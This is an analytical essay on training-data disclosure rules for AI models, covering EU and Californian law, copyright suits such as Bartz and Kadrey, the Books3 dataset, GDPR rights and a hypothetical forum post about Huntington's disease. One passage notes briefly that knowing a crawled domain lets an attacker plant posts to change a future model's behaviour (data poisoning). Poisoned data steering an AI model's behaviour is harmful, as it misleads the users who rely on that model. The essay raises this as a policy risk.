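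Shen and colleagues call the distance between lawmakers' aims and the disclosures they require the "specification gap". It is widest for individuals. Recital 107 says the summary should help copyright holders enforce their rights, but an author needs to know whether her own book was used, and the template requires nothing more specific than domains and datasets. In California she can learn whether the data includes any copyrighted material, but almost any large collection of web pages does, because copyright arises automatically when someone writes something down.

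xAI turned this gap into a legal argument. In its lawsuit against AB 2013, the company complained that the law doesn't make clear how the information would be valuable to consumers, and that the true beneficiaries are competitors.

The paper's statement that no current policy mandates membership access for personal data goes too far. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to see their own data, which is close to a legal right to have a membership query answered. But an answer can be hard to get. Warso and colleagues report that some developers said they couldn't specify what personal data their training data contained. They also cite a task force of European data protection authorities, which said in 2024 that technical impossibility was no excuse for failing to comply. Authors have no comparable general right to ask about their works.

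Even the right level of disclosure may not show whether a model is biased. An auditor with a good sample could establish that a group is underrepresented, but the developer may have compensated by giving that group's documents more weight during training. Shen and colleagues conclude that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. The auditor would also have to test the model.

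The added row on dangerous capabilities has two levels because it covers two tasks. Vincent, in *Making an "if you like X, you might want to support Y" argument for data-focused policy*, expects information about training data to be highly predictive of how well a model does on a given test, so a good dataset description could help forecasters. A safety evaluator who wants to know whether data filtering worked needs much more detail. If the filter missed dangerous laboratory instructions in 1 of every 10 million documents, a dataset of 10 billion documents would contain 1,000 with such instructions. The bias auditor's random sample of 100,000 documents would have a 99 percent chance of containing none of them.

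### One forum post and its readers

Imagine that a woman in Ghent posts on a small forum for families affected by Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. She describes her brother's diagnosis and symptoms, and mentions his first name, his job and their town. A developer's crawler copies the page, and the post ends up in the training data of a general-purpose AI model.

The sister holds the copyright and wants to know whether the developer used her post. The forum is probably too small to appear in the template's list of top domains. Even if it did, she wouldn't know, because the crawler might have missed her thread or a filter might have removed it. She needs a membership query, but that could also mislead her. If the developer deleted her post but kept a reply that quoted half of it, a search for the exact full text would find nothing.

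Her brother wants the post removed and doesn't want anyone else to find it. He may not know it exists, in which case he can't submit its text and would have to search by name and town. A public search tool would allow that, but his employer could use it too. An itemised list of web addresses would be worse, because it would lead readers straight to the page.

A bias auditor wants counts by group and has little interest in this one post. The counts might show how much of the medical text is about men, about people with rare diseases, or in Dutch. To produce them, someone has to label the post as being about a Flemish man with Huntington's disease. That label is special-category data, the kind of personal data that EU law protects most strictly.

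A researcher who tests the model on medical questions needs to know whether the forum contained those questions or discussions of their answers, because a high score might otherwise show only that the model had memorised them. The researcher can check this by submitting the test questions as membership queries, and does not need to see the sister's post.

A safety evaluator would care about virology papers and ignore the forum, unless the developer had used a crude filter. A filter that deleted every page with a lot of disease vocabulary might remove both the virology papers and the families' stories. That might satisfy the evaluator, but the bias auditor would want to know that patients' own accounts were missing.

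A competitor needs only the forum's name. If the model is unusually good at talking with patients, a rival that learns the source can crawl the same forum or offer its owners a licensing deal.

The domain name is also enough for an attacker. Anyone who knows that a developer collects posts from a small forum can join it and write posts intended to change how the next model behaves (data poisoning). A fraudster could use the name to find frightened families. Publishing the domain would therefore give the competitor and the attacker all they wanted without answering the sister's, the brother's or the auditor's questions.

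### Five kinds of conflict

The interests in this post conflict in five ways, and publishing more detail resolves only one of them.

Some readers need more detail about the training data than others. One person may ask about a single document, while an auditor asks about totals. Disclosing every document would meet both needs, because the auditor could count the documents, whereas nobody can work back from a total to a single post. The remaining obstacle is the work involved, since the developer has to keep an index and someone has to label the documents.

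Readers also differ in what they can understand and what they intend to do with it, and more detail makes both problems worse. Shen and colleagues compare the situation with US home loans, where some 50 disclosure forms overwhelm borrowers and don't curb predatory lending. They propose that developers write for journalists, academics and non-profits, who can explain the data to everyone else. That would help the sister, but it wouldn't stop the competitor from reading the disclosure. In *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, which is about algorithms that make decisions about people, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) point out that the audiences for disclosure overlap, since competitors are also members of the public. Giving auditors details that competitors can't see would therefore require restricted access.

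The purposes also conflict over when to disclose, and the level of detail hardly affects these conflicts. The sister would have liked to hear about the crawl before training, when she could still have opted out. Matulionyte (2026), in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency*, notes that rights holders who would rather sell a licence than sue also need to know whether a developer plans to use their work. The brother has even more reason to want early notice, because deleting the post from the dataset after training doesn't remove its influence from the model. The auditor has to wait until the developer has finished filtering, since an audit of the raw crawl would include data that wasn't used in training. An attacker benefits most from learning about a source while the developer still plans to crawl it again. The EU summary comes out when the model does, which suits the auditor fairly well but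 is too late for the sister and her brother.

Sometimes the information that serves one purpose damages another. The web address that proves the sister's case also exposes her brother. A researcher can use the domain to learn about the quality of the medical data, but an attacker can use it to find out where to post. More detail makes this conflict worse, and how much worse depends on what outsiders could already find. The forum is public, so a list wouldn't reveal a secret, but people would learn from it that the forum was worth looking at.

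Finally, liability under one law can discourage disclosure for every other purpose. A developer that confirms it used the post gives the sister evidence for a copyright claim and her brother evidence for a complaint about his health data. A vague answer is safer for the developer, but it also withholds information from the auditor and the researcher, even though neither was going to sue. More detail increases the risk because each additional item disclosed could support another claim.

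Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may rationally prefer to break California's disclosure law, AB 2013. The law has no penalties of its own, so they expect the state to enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. US copyright law, by contrast, allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work. Orr also says that copyright litigation has given developers an incentive to be opaque, and Tech Policy Press attributes their growing secrecy partly to a wish to "skirt liability".

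The calculation is different in the EU, where the fines are far larger. But those fines only help if the AI Office penalises vague summaries as well as missing ones.

### The case for one clear objective

Shen and colleagues advise lawmakers to focus a disclosure on a clear objective and match the required information to it. "Disclosures aimed at addressing too many things may cause confusion", they write, and disclosure isn't the right tool for every goal.

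Researchers have long proposed "nutrition labels" for datasets, and much of the paper's evidence comes from how well nutrition labels work on food. Besides the specification gap, the paper identifies an "enforcement gap" between what the law requires and what companies do, and an "impact gap" between accurate disclosure and any change in behaviour.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed standard nutrition labels in 1973. In 1994 it tested random samples and found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Shen and colleagues take these figures from the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling. Competitors did much of the policing. The juice company POM Wonderful, for example, went to the Supreme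 Court for the right to sue Coca-Cola over a drink sold as pomegranate juice.

Disclosure rules would be harder to enforce for AI than for food. An inspector can buy a box of cereal and send it to a laboratory, but no laboratory can recover the complete list of training documents from a finished model.

Sesame labelling illustrates the impact gap. When US law began to require allergen labelling for sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient. Some bakeries had added sesame on purpose, because declaring it was easier than guaranteeing that none had got in by accident. The labels were accurate, but people with sesame allergies had fewer products they could eat.

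Developers can over-report too. Google's statement under AB 2013 is a single brief text for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. According to the statement, the datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". This claim is hard to disprove and doesn't help anyone choose between two products.

The food comparison strongly supports better enforcement but only weakly supports the single objective. The FDA would have had the same trouble checking a label that listed only vitamins. The sesame rule backfired even though its objective, protecting people with one allergy, was about as clear as a disclosure rule's can be.

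The specification gap is a better argument for the advice. Lawmakers who want to help authors find out whether a developer used their books have to ask what an author would need to know, and they will see that a list of dataset types isn't enough. If they name five purposes at once, they can always defend a weak disclosure by saying it helps a little with one of those purposes.

Geist (2026), in *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*, comes close to following this advice by recommending one law with three separate duties. Companies would publish their safety and escalation policies, disclose the works in their training data, and report each year on government and police demands for user data. Someone who thinks the duty to disclose works is too weak could then challenge that duty alone. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, want companies to begin by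 asking who will read a disclosure and what decisions it might inform.

Even a single purpose may not lead to a single format. Matulionyte considers only copyright, and compares publishing whole datasets, publishing summaries, and having someone certify the data. She finds that each may suit some datasets but not others, for which it may be too expensive, conflict with privacy or trade secrets, or be ineffective.

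### The case for a common baseline

The European Commission took the opposite approach, describing its template as a "common minimal baseline". Hugging Face defends the idea more fully in *Policy Questions Blog 1*, which is based on a statement to a US government advisory committee. It proposes that all developers list each dataset they used, its size and purpose, its sources, and the conditions on which they obtained the data from those sources. Hugging Face concedes that this wouldn't be enough for full accountability, but argues that other forms of regulation won't work without it.

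A common outline is useful because outsiders often don't know what to ask until they have seen one. One reader might notice that a few websites dominate a web crawl and check them for bias, while another might notice that one company signed most of the licensing deals. A regulator that wrote a separate form for each known purpose would miss purposes nobody had thought of yet. A common form also takes less work to fill in than seven separate ones, and it makes models easier to compare. Shen and colleagues also want standardised reporting, and cite the EU's common format as an example.

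There is also a political advantage, because copyright organisations had the influence to start a disclosure duty that also benefited researchers and privacy advocates, who would have struggled to get laws of their own.

Baselines can also grow. Harvard's Ash Center gives the example of US securities law, whose first reporting rules in the 1930s didn't standardise the reports. Felix Frankfurter, an adviser to President Roosevelt, called the rules "a modest first installment". Investors pressed for more disclosure, accountants and rating agencies came to depend on the reports, and Congress strengthened the rules after successive crises.

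Training-data summaries may not develop the way securities disclosure did. Investors had money at stake and could pay analysts to read the reports, while the sister in Ghent has one forum post at stake. Securities disclosure also developed mainly to protect investors, so it supports Shen and colleagues' position at least as much as it supports a baseline for everyone.

The claim that every other mechanism needs a baseline is also too broad. If the sister could submit her post and get a reliable yes or no, she wouldn't need a list of datasets. A baseline is most useful to people who study the data as a whole, such as researchers, bias auditors and companies that build on the model. Individuals mostly need answers about particular items, which a public summary can't give without becoming an itemised list. It therefore makes sense to keep a common summary for the first group and create separate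 ways for individuals to ask.

A shared document can still help different readers find what concerns them. Blankvoort and colleagues, for example, graded each section of the EU summaries separately because they expected some people to care more about user data than synthetic data.

### What a list of contents leaves out

Orr's objection applies both to a common baseline and to separate disclosures. Even a detailed list of what is in a dataset gives little insight into why it is there. Developers don't disclose how their crawlers find new pages or prioritise them, although these choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. A small Dutch-language forum would be at a disadvantage even before any filtering.

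A higher level of disclosure can't fix this. With full access to the final training data, the auditor could find the sister's post, but she couldn't tell whether the developer had sought out patients' stories or picked them up by accident. She also wouldn't see the posts the developer had thrown away. If a quality filter had removed most of the Dutch-language threads and kept the English ones, she would find few Dutch posts and might conclude that Dutch speakers seldom wrote any.

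The 2024 blueprint by Warso and colleagues would have answered part of this objection. It would have required developers to explain how their crawlers selected links, why each dataset suited its purpose, and why they chose their filtering methods. Developers would also have had to report whether anyone had done an ethical review and what the outcome was.

Orr's own account reveals a weakness in a duty to give reasons. Orr describes dataset creation as improvised and repetitive, and says that documentation later turns it into a tidy story in which the decisions no longer look open to challenge. A company required to explain its choices publicly would probably write another tidy story, and readers would find its motives even harder to check than its list of sources. Records from the time of the decision, such as the test results that led a team to drop a forum, would be better evidence, but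 they are also among the records a developer would least like its competitors to see.

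## Does enforcing copyright require a list of works?

Copyright organisations started the campaign for training-data disclosure, and many of them want an itemised list of every work or web address used in training. Most copyright owners could manage with less, because they need only a reliable answer about whether their own works were used. Even a complete list would not establish whether the developer had broken the law. Any disclosure that helps an author sue also gives developers a reason to disclose less to researchers and auditors as well as to authors.

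### No claim without proof

A novelist who sues a developer for copying her book has to prove that the developer used it, as Matulionyte explains. The evidence is on the developer's servers, and neither the finished model nor a public summary is a reliable substitute, so she needs information about individual works. In the United States, she can usually get it only by suing and then asking the court to order the developer to hand over documents.

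Many artists can't afford that, according to *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill called AB 412. The analysis describes a little-known artist who finds an AI-generated image that resembles her work. Similarity alone doesn't prove copying, because two people can make similar pictures independently. She also has to show that the developer had access to her work, which is hard if few people have seen it.

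Rights holders make the same argument about licences, but it is weaker there. A newspaper can sell a developer access to its archive without proving that the developer copied last year's articles. Proof would mainly help the newspaper get a better price. Meta, for example, tried to license books from several publishers, found it harder than expected, and downloaded pirated copies instead. If the publishers had known that, they could have bargained from a much stronger position.

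The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital-rights group that opposed AB 412, replies that copyright owners already face no significant barrier to suing. It counts more than 100 US copyright lawsuits against AI companies, most of them over training data, and says courts have sometimes made assumptions against the companies when the data was unclear. But this count leaves out owners who never sued because they lacked evidence or money. Several of the cases brought by authors also began from a dataset that a developer had publicly named.

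### Can anyone compile the list?

Listing web addresses is not especially hard. Ten billion addresses of 100 characters each take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Identifying the works at those addresses and their owners is harder. EFF points out that one website may hold millions of posts and photographs with no reliable copyright information, that the US Copyright Office offers no way to run mass automated searches, and that photographers and newspapers can register works in groups with little detail about each item. An owner may also register a work after the developer has searched.

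Buick (2025), in *Copyright and AI training data*, adds that titles, authors and dates are often wrong or missing in scraped data, and that correcting them could cost enough to drive out small developers. British start-ups made a similar argument to their government. In the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), developers also said that a single item can contain several works with different owners, and that they don't use everything they collect. The creative industries answered that companies must already know what they trained on. Both can be right, since a company can know which files it used without knowing who owns the works in them.

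Books are the easiest case, and a US court has already produced a long list of them. In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a federal judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). The parties needed to know which books qualified in order to divide the money.

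The Works List began with the files in two pirate collections. Roughly 3 million were duplicates and 2.5 million were not in English, according to The Romance Studio's *Anthropic Settlement Portal Goes Live*. The settlement also excluded foreign works and works without a US copyright registration, as Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) explains. The final list contained 482,460 titles. Rights holders could search it on the settlement's website by title, author, publisher or ISBN. A match gave them the registration number they needed to file a claim.

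The administrator then had to find the owners. According to the court's *Order on Final Approval* (2026), the administrator got contact details from authors' organisations, more than 170 publishers, an ISBN database, the Copyright Office, commercial sources such as Amazon, and web searches. It sent notices to 594,945 potential claimants, who together were connected to 99.98 percent of the listed works. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that owners filed claims for 440,490 works, or 91.3 percent of the list, and that participation in class actions is typically below 10 percent.

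So it is possible to match nearly half a million works to their owners, and the owners respond when about $3,000 per book is at stake. But these books had ISBNs, registrations and publishers, which a photograph on a forum usually lacks. The parties also kept the number manageable partly by excluding the works that were hardest to trace. A French novelist whose book was in the same pirate library but had no US registration got neither an entry on the list nor a payment.

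The Works List also doesn't show which books Anthropic used for training. Anthropic trained on only some of the books it acquired and kept others for possible later use, although Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) describes the listed books as having been used to train Claude, Anthropic's AI model. An author who finds her title on the list knows that it was among the pirated files, but she can't be sure that a model was trained on it.

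### What a list leaves unproved

Buick mainly objects that disclosure only helps people enforce existing law. Japan and Singapore allow developers to copy works for computational analysis without the owner's permission, so an author who found her novel on a list of works copied there might have no claim.

US law is less settled. The outcome depends largely on fair use, which allows some copying without permission after a court weighs its purpose and its effect on the market. In *Bartz*, the judge ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge found Meta's training fair on the evidence presented, but said authors would often win with better evidence of market harm. A third court ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on material from Westlaw, a service it hoped to compete with.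 An appeals court agreed in September 2026 but distinguished the tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

These rulings weaken the case for a list that gives only titles. Anthropic had pirated millions of books. It had also bought millions in print, then cut them up and scanned them, which the judge allowed. A list of titles would show the same entry for a lawful copy and an unlawful one, so an author would also need to know where the developer got its copy.

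European copyright owners need even more information, because their claims depend on lawful access and opt-outs. A novelist would need to know which site the developer copied her book from, when, and whether an opt-out applied there on that day. An entry with a source and a date would help her far more than one with only a title.

### Four alternatives to a public list

A developer could answer each copyright owner separately instead of publishing a full list. Alternatively, a court could assume that the developer used an owner's work unless the developer shows otherwise. The table compares four such approaches with a public list.

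| Approach | Who learns what | Who pays | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public itemised list | Everyone learns about every listed work | The developer | The European Parliament supports itemised disclosure; EU law doesn't require it |
| Voluntary answers under the EU template | A site owner may learn whether the developer scraped the site | The developer, if it answers | In effect, with no duty to answer |
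| California's AB 412 | Owners of registered works learn which of their own works the developer found | The developer | Failed in August 2026 |
| The US TRAIN Act | Owners get copies or records of their own works, in confidence | The developer searches; the owner prepares the subpoena | Introduced in both houses of Congress |
| Presumption of use | Nobody learns anything unless the developer produces records in its defence | The developer, if it can't rebut the presumption | The French Senate has passed a bill; Parliament wants an EU version |

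A developer can ignore a question under the EU template at no cost, which leaves a small publisher where it started.

AB 412 would have required developers to answer copyright owners' requests. EFF objected to a May 2026 version, which it read as requiring developers to keep a running list of copyrighted works. By 30 June, the bill's text, the California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2025), had dropped the running list. Instead, an owner would submit proof of identity and the registration numbers of her works. The developer would then have 30 days to search its datasets, including for cropped, resized or excerpted copies, and send her a list of matches. This addresses much of EFF's objection, because the owner supplies the ownership information and the developer only has to look for matches.

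The search could still be difficult. The developer couldn't demand a copy of the work in a form suitable for training, so artists didn't have to hand over work they wanted to keep out of a model. But a registration number doesn't show what a photograph looks like, so the developer would need at least a small version of the image or a digital fingerprint (a short code computed from the image).

A developer that answered late would have owed the owner $1,000 a day or the owner's actual losses, whichever was greater. Legislators then added a requirement that the owner give 30 days' notice before suing, and a developer that answered within that time would have owed nothing. A developer could therefore have ignored every request until it received a notice, then answered and avoided the penalty.

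The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 16 in 2025, and two Senate committees approved it in June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. It was held in committee on 13 August, so it did not become law that session.

The U.S. Senate's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025), or TRAIN Act, would let a copyright owner get a subpoena from a court clerk without first filing a lawsuit. She would have to swear that she believes in good faith that the developer trained on her work. The developer would then have to give her copies of her works, or records that identify them with certainty. If it refused, a court would presume that it had copied the work, though the developer could rebut this or argue fair use. An owner who acted in bad faith could face sanctions.

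The TRAIN Act would also cover unregistered works, including the forum posts and sketches that AB 412 left out. But it doesn't expressly require the owner to name each work, and a developer that received a vague request would again have to work out who owns what. House members introduced a matching bill in January 2026, according to Chen (2026). In May, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as introduced.

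Neither bill requires the developer to say where it got a work. An author like the *Bartz* plaintiffs might learn that Anthropic had her novel without learning that the copy was pirated. Requiring the source and the date of copying would make both bills more useful to copyright owners and add little work for developers, at least those that have kept that information.

Many developers may not have kept their training data. AB 412 covered only datasets and records that a developer "maintained", so one that had deleted its data could truthfully report no matches. EU copyright law even encourages deletion because, as Buick notes, developers may keep copies made for data mining only as long as the mining requires.

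### Presuming that a work was used

When records are missing, the law could presume that the developer used the work. In its resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), adopted on 10 March by 460 votes to 71, the European Parliament asks the Commission to propose such a presumption. If a developer had not fully met its transparency duties, a court would assume that it had used the protected work unless the developer proved otherwise. A developer that lost would also pay the owner's reasonable legal costs.

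In its strongest statement on lists, Parliament says in the preamble to the same resolution that transparency "must consist of an itemised list" of all the protected content used. In the milder numbered requests that follow, Parliament asks the Commission to improve the template and to have developers document their sources to a trusted intermediary, such as the EU's intellectual property office. The preamble suggests that this office could notify the owners. Parliament could therefore get what it asks for without a public list. The resolution isn't law, and the Commission doesn't have to follow it.

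France has gone further towards legislation. After talks between rights holders and AI companies failed, senators introduced a bill, described in the Sénat's *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA*, that would presume developers had used cultural works. The Senate passed it, and in June 2026 the lower house's culture committee left it unchanged.

A single indication that makes use plausible would be enough to trigger the bill's presumption, according to *Amendement N°AC15* (Thevenot, 2026), which proposed requiring several serious and consistent indications instead. *Amendement N°51* (Midy, 2026) proposed a report on whether developers would respond to the bill by leaving French works out of their training data. That worry is speculative, but a model trained on less French writing would be worse for linguistic and cultural diversity, another purpose of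 disclosure, even if the presumption worked perfectly for French authors.

The two presumptions also create different incentives. Under Parliament's version, a developer can avoid the presumption by disclosing everything required. Under the French bill, disclosure alone doesn't help, and a developer needs good records to show that it didn't use a work.

The British government has chosen none of these for now. More than 90 percent of respondents to its consultation agreed that developers should disclose their sources, though most responses reflected the views of rights holders and many followed template letters. In its March 2026 report, the government proposed to develop best practice with industry and experts, which might inform later legislation. HSF Kramer's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* notes that the House of Lords had just called for mandatory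 transparency.

Some respondents suggested a workable compromise. Developers would publish a list of the databases they used, which would give researchers an overview. A copyright owner, such as a novelist, who was checking for a particular breach could request details about individual works, much as people can already request their personal data. Nobody would have to match billions of pages to their owners in advance.

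### How disclosure becomes evidence

Developers resist these rules because any of them would give copyright owners evidence for lawsuits. The history of one dataset shows how much evidence a single name can provide.

Books3 was a collection of 196,640 books in plain text that the programmer Shawn Presser put online in 2020. The books came from a pirate library. EleutherAI, a group of open-source researchers, included them in the Pile, a large public dataset for training language models. Meta's February 2023 paper on its first Llama model included a table of the training sources and their proportions. About 4.5 percent of the data came from two collections of books, and the paper named Books3 as one of them.

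Naming Books3 amounted to publishing an itemised list, because anyone could download the dataset. Three authors sued Meta on 7 July 2023, in the case that became *Kadrey*, and their complaint cited the paper. Later that year *The Atlantic* published a search tool covering about 183,000 of the books. A large developer could leave a dataset of this size unnamed under the EU template's 3 percent rule.

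Meta's next papers said much less about sources. The Llama 2 paper, dated 18 July 2023, described the data as a mix from publicly available sources and named no datasets. The Llama 3 paper of July 2024 still didn't say where the books came from, though it explained the filtering at length and gave proportions by subject, with half of the data on general knowledge and a quarter on mathematics and reasoning.

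The Llama 2 paper came out only eleven days after the complaint, when the model was already finished, so the lawsuit may not be why Meta withheld its sources. But Meta already had reason to expect trouble, because authors had sued OpenAI in June and artists had sued image-model companies in January. OpenAI had stopped naming its sources before any author sued it. Its GPT-3 paper in 2020 listed a filtered version of Common Crawl, a second web collection, two collections of books and Wikipedia, while the GPT-4 report of March 2023 mentioned only public and licensed data. OpenAI cited competition and safety, and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, explained that details would make its models easier to replicate and help careless or malicious people build powerful ones.

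Buick finds these reasons largely unconvincing and reports that concern about liability is "widely speculated" to be the main motive. That is an inference, but what Meta chose to publish supports it. The Llama 3 paper disclosed data proportions and filtering methods, which were useful to competitors, but omitted the names of the book collections, which would have been more useful to authors' lawyers.

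There is better evidence for one decision. In early 2025, court filings in *Kadrey* made public an internal Meta email containing proposals to reduce the company's legal exposure if it trained on LibGen, another pirate library. One proposal was not to disclose the training. The email connects secrecy with legal risk, but only for one dataset at one company, so it doesn't explain every omission in the industry.

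Companies may also keep fewer records because they fear creating evidence against themselves. Buick cites an April 2024 *Washington Post* investigation that linked the lack of internal records at many AI companies to this fear. Missing records do more damage than a vague public summary, because a regulator can demand the details a summary leaves out only if the company recorded them.

Researchers and auditors lost information that they would have used for purposes other than litigation. With Books3, a linguist could count the books in each language, and a bias auditor could check how many authors were women. In August 2023, a Danish anti-piracy group had the main copy taken offline. For Llama 2 and Llama 3, there was no named collection of books to examine.

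The evidence from 2026 is mostly indirect. The industry groups that opposed AB 412 objected that it would create "a state-compelled prelitigation discovery regime", as quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Their other objections included cost and the exposure of proprietary information, but the objection about discovery shows that companies saw requests for information as a first step towards being sued. Liability is a plausible but unproven explanation for the domain lists missing from the EU summaries.

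Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 mentions "acquired physical texts", a small sign that disclosure can recover. A year earlier, the judge in *Bartz* had ruled that buying and scanning printed books was lawful. Anthropic may have had other reasons to mention the texts, but companies can disclose a practice much more easily after a court has approved it. If this case is typical, clearer copyright law could improve transparency more than a longer disclosure form would.

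### Would protection from lawsuits produce better disclosure?

Restricting the use of disclosures as evidence would weaken the liability effect. US aviation law similarly keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's final accident reports out of damages trials. The board can then investigate without worrying about how a jury would read its report, and lawyers for victims' families gather the facts themselves.

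The comparison works poorly for a public summary. If the summary were only inadmissible as evidence, a novelist who found her title in it could still sue and ask the court to order the release of the dataset, so the developer would gain little. A law barring any lawsuit that began from a disclosure would protect the developer far more, but the summary could then no longer help copyright holders enforce their rights, as Recital 107 expects it to. Such limits make more sense for information that only an auditor or researcher sees.

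The TRAIN Act takes nearly the opposite approach. Copyright owners could use a developer's records only to protect their own rights and couldn't pass them on without permission. This would stop a competitor from getting the records through a friendly author, but it would also keep them from bias auditors.

A safe harbour would instead reward disclosure by exempting developers that meet certain conditions from a duty or a penalty. French deputies rejected one in *Amendement N° AC9* (Bothorel, 2026), which would have lifted the presumption of use for any developer that met its transparency duties under Article 53 of the AI Act. They had good reason to reject it, because those duties don't include naming works. A developer could have completed the EU form and escaped the presumption, leaving a novelist with no more proof than before.

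AB 412 contained a better exemption. It excused developers from answering copyright owners' requests about models trained only on datasets that anyone could obtain free of charge. Owners and researchers could search such datasets themselves, so the exemption encouraged the openness that the risk of liability discourages. A public dataset can still consist of pirated books, as Books3 did, but the exemption did not stop owners from suing for infringement.

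Lower damages might do more to encourage disclosure. At the US maximum of $150,000 per wilfully infringed work, damages for the 482,460 books on the *Bartz* list would come to about $72 billion, or 48 times the settlement. Even a small chance of owing that much gives a developer a strong reason not to disclose what it used. Lawmakers could cap damages for works that a developer had disclosed accurately and promptly, and keep the full amount for works it had hidden. Copyright owners would give up some potential damages in exchange for knowing which developers had used their works. Many would probably reject that trade, and a cap set too low would let developers treat infringement as a cheap licence.

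The most radical remedy is to pay creators without requiring them to prove that their work was used. Under a statutory licence, the law permits the copying and requires the developer to pay for it. India is considering a version in which developers would owe royalties once they commercialise a system. The Centre for Intellectual Property Policy and Management at Bournemouth University told the British government that a levy on AI systems would spare developers the cost of negotiating thousands of separate licences. A developer that owed the same amount whether or not it disclosed using a book would have much less reason to hide that use.

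Someone would still have to divide the money. Equal shares for every registered work would be simple but would pay the same for a pamphlet as for an encyclopaedia. Sales or library loans could substitute for use, though they would favour authors who are already successful. Payment by actual use would again require records, but the developer could give them to the organisation that distributes the money instead of publishing them.

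The UK Government doubts that anyone could find a rate that all sides would consider fair, and notes that many owners and developers prefer exclusive licences. The European Parliament opposes a global licence for a flat payment, although it wants the Commission to examine compensation for past uses. A levy would also take away the right to refuse. A novelist who doesn't want any model trained on her books would be paid anyway, and to object she would still need to know whether a developer had used them.

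## Can disclosure protect privacy and support bias audits at the same time?

A public list of training data takes little privacy from a novelist whose book is already on sale, but it could harm a man whose sister posted about his Huntington's disease more than the training itself does. Publishing totals instead would give a bias auditor much of what she needs without exposing him. To produce those totals, however, a company must label individual posts, and the AI Act allows it to label sensitive data only if it does not share that data with others.

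### What data-protection law requires

Information about an identifiable person stays under the GDPR even if anyone can read it online. The law doesn't make companies publish an inventory of it. Instead, it gives each person rights against whoever holds the information, and four of them matter for training data:

- Notice: a company that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person must tell them what kinds of data it has and where it came from, usually within a month.
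- Access: anyone can ask whether a company is using their data, and get a copy along with whatever the company knows about the source.
- Erasure: a person can have data deleted on certain grounds, for example because the company used it unlawfully.
- Objection: if a company relies on its own "legitimate interest" instead of consent, a person can object because of their particular situation. The company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

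Notifying people is hardest after a web crawl, because a developer that copies billions of pages has no contact details for most of the people on them. The GDPR excuses a company from notifying people individually where that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, as long as it makes the information public. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, says in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that developers that scrape the web can use this exception only when they fully meet its conditions. A developer also cannot assume that people expect their data to be used for training just because its privacy policy mentions it.

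Access raises a different problem. If a company can show that it can't tell which records concern the person asking, the rights of access and erasure don't apply unless that person supplies more information. To find out whether the developer has the post, the brother might have to provide his surname, his town and the text of the post, which could be more than the crawler collected about him.

The Irish regulator had asked the EDPB whether a finished model still counts as personal data, and the Board answered that it depends on the model. A model is anonymous only if the chances of extracting personal data about the people in its training data, and of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. Otherwise the GDPR applies to the model as well as to the dataset. A hospital that adopts someone else's model should therefore check that the developer didn't build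 it by processing personal data unlawfully, including by looking at where the data came from. This gives the hospital its own reason to read a training-content summary.

The Board also suggests measures that go beyond the legal minimum. Developers could wait between collecting data and training on it, so that people have time to object, or let anyone opt out without giving a reason. They could also publish their collection criteria and details of all the datasets they used. But the Board counts it as a privacy risk if someone can work out from a model's behaviour whether a person's data was in the training set (membership inference). It wants the public to learn more about the datasets without strangers learning anything about the people in them, which is possible if developers publish a list of dataset names but not if they publish a list of pages.

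### Why a summary rarely answers a personal question

A training-content summary can help a privacy regulator decide whether to investigate. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* lists "privacy watchdogs" among the readers with a legitimate interest in such a summary. The summary seldom helps individuals, because the EU template covers only the largest domains. Even a complete list would often mislead people, because personal data usually spreads beyond the site where its owner posted it.

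*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence of this. The team audited DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. Its compilers released a table of links and captions, and a script downloads the images. In April 2025 the team ran the script on a random 0.1 percent of the table, or 12.8 million entries. They found 168 résumés in this sample from people whose existence they could confirm online, mostly through LinkedIn.

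Of the 168 résumés, 134 came from three domains, bing.net, pinimg.com and slidesharecdn.com, which serve images for Bing, Pinterest and SlideShare. A designer who had posted her résumé on her own website would look for that site in a list of domains, not find it, and wrongly conclude that her résumé wasn't in the dataset.

Many people whose information is in the data didn't post it themselves. Some of the résumés gave a referee's contact details, the name of the applicant's father or the birth dates of the applicant's children. One image showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with a caption giving the child's full name and condition. Someone in that child's position wouldn't know which websites to look for.

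### How more detail can expose people

A web address alone can identify someone. For example, "jan-peeters.example/my-diagnosis" contains a person's name and a hint about his health. Listing only the domain, as the EU template does, removes the hint but leaves the name. The template mostly avoids this problem because it covers only the domains that supplied the most content, and few of those belong to one person. A list long enough to help the owners of small websites would include many personal domains.

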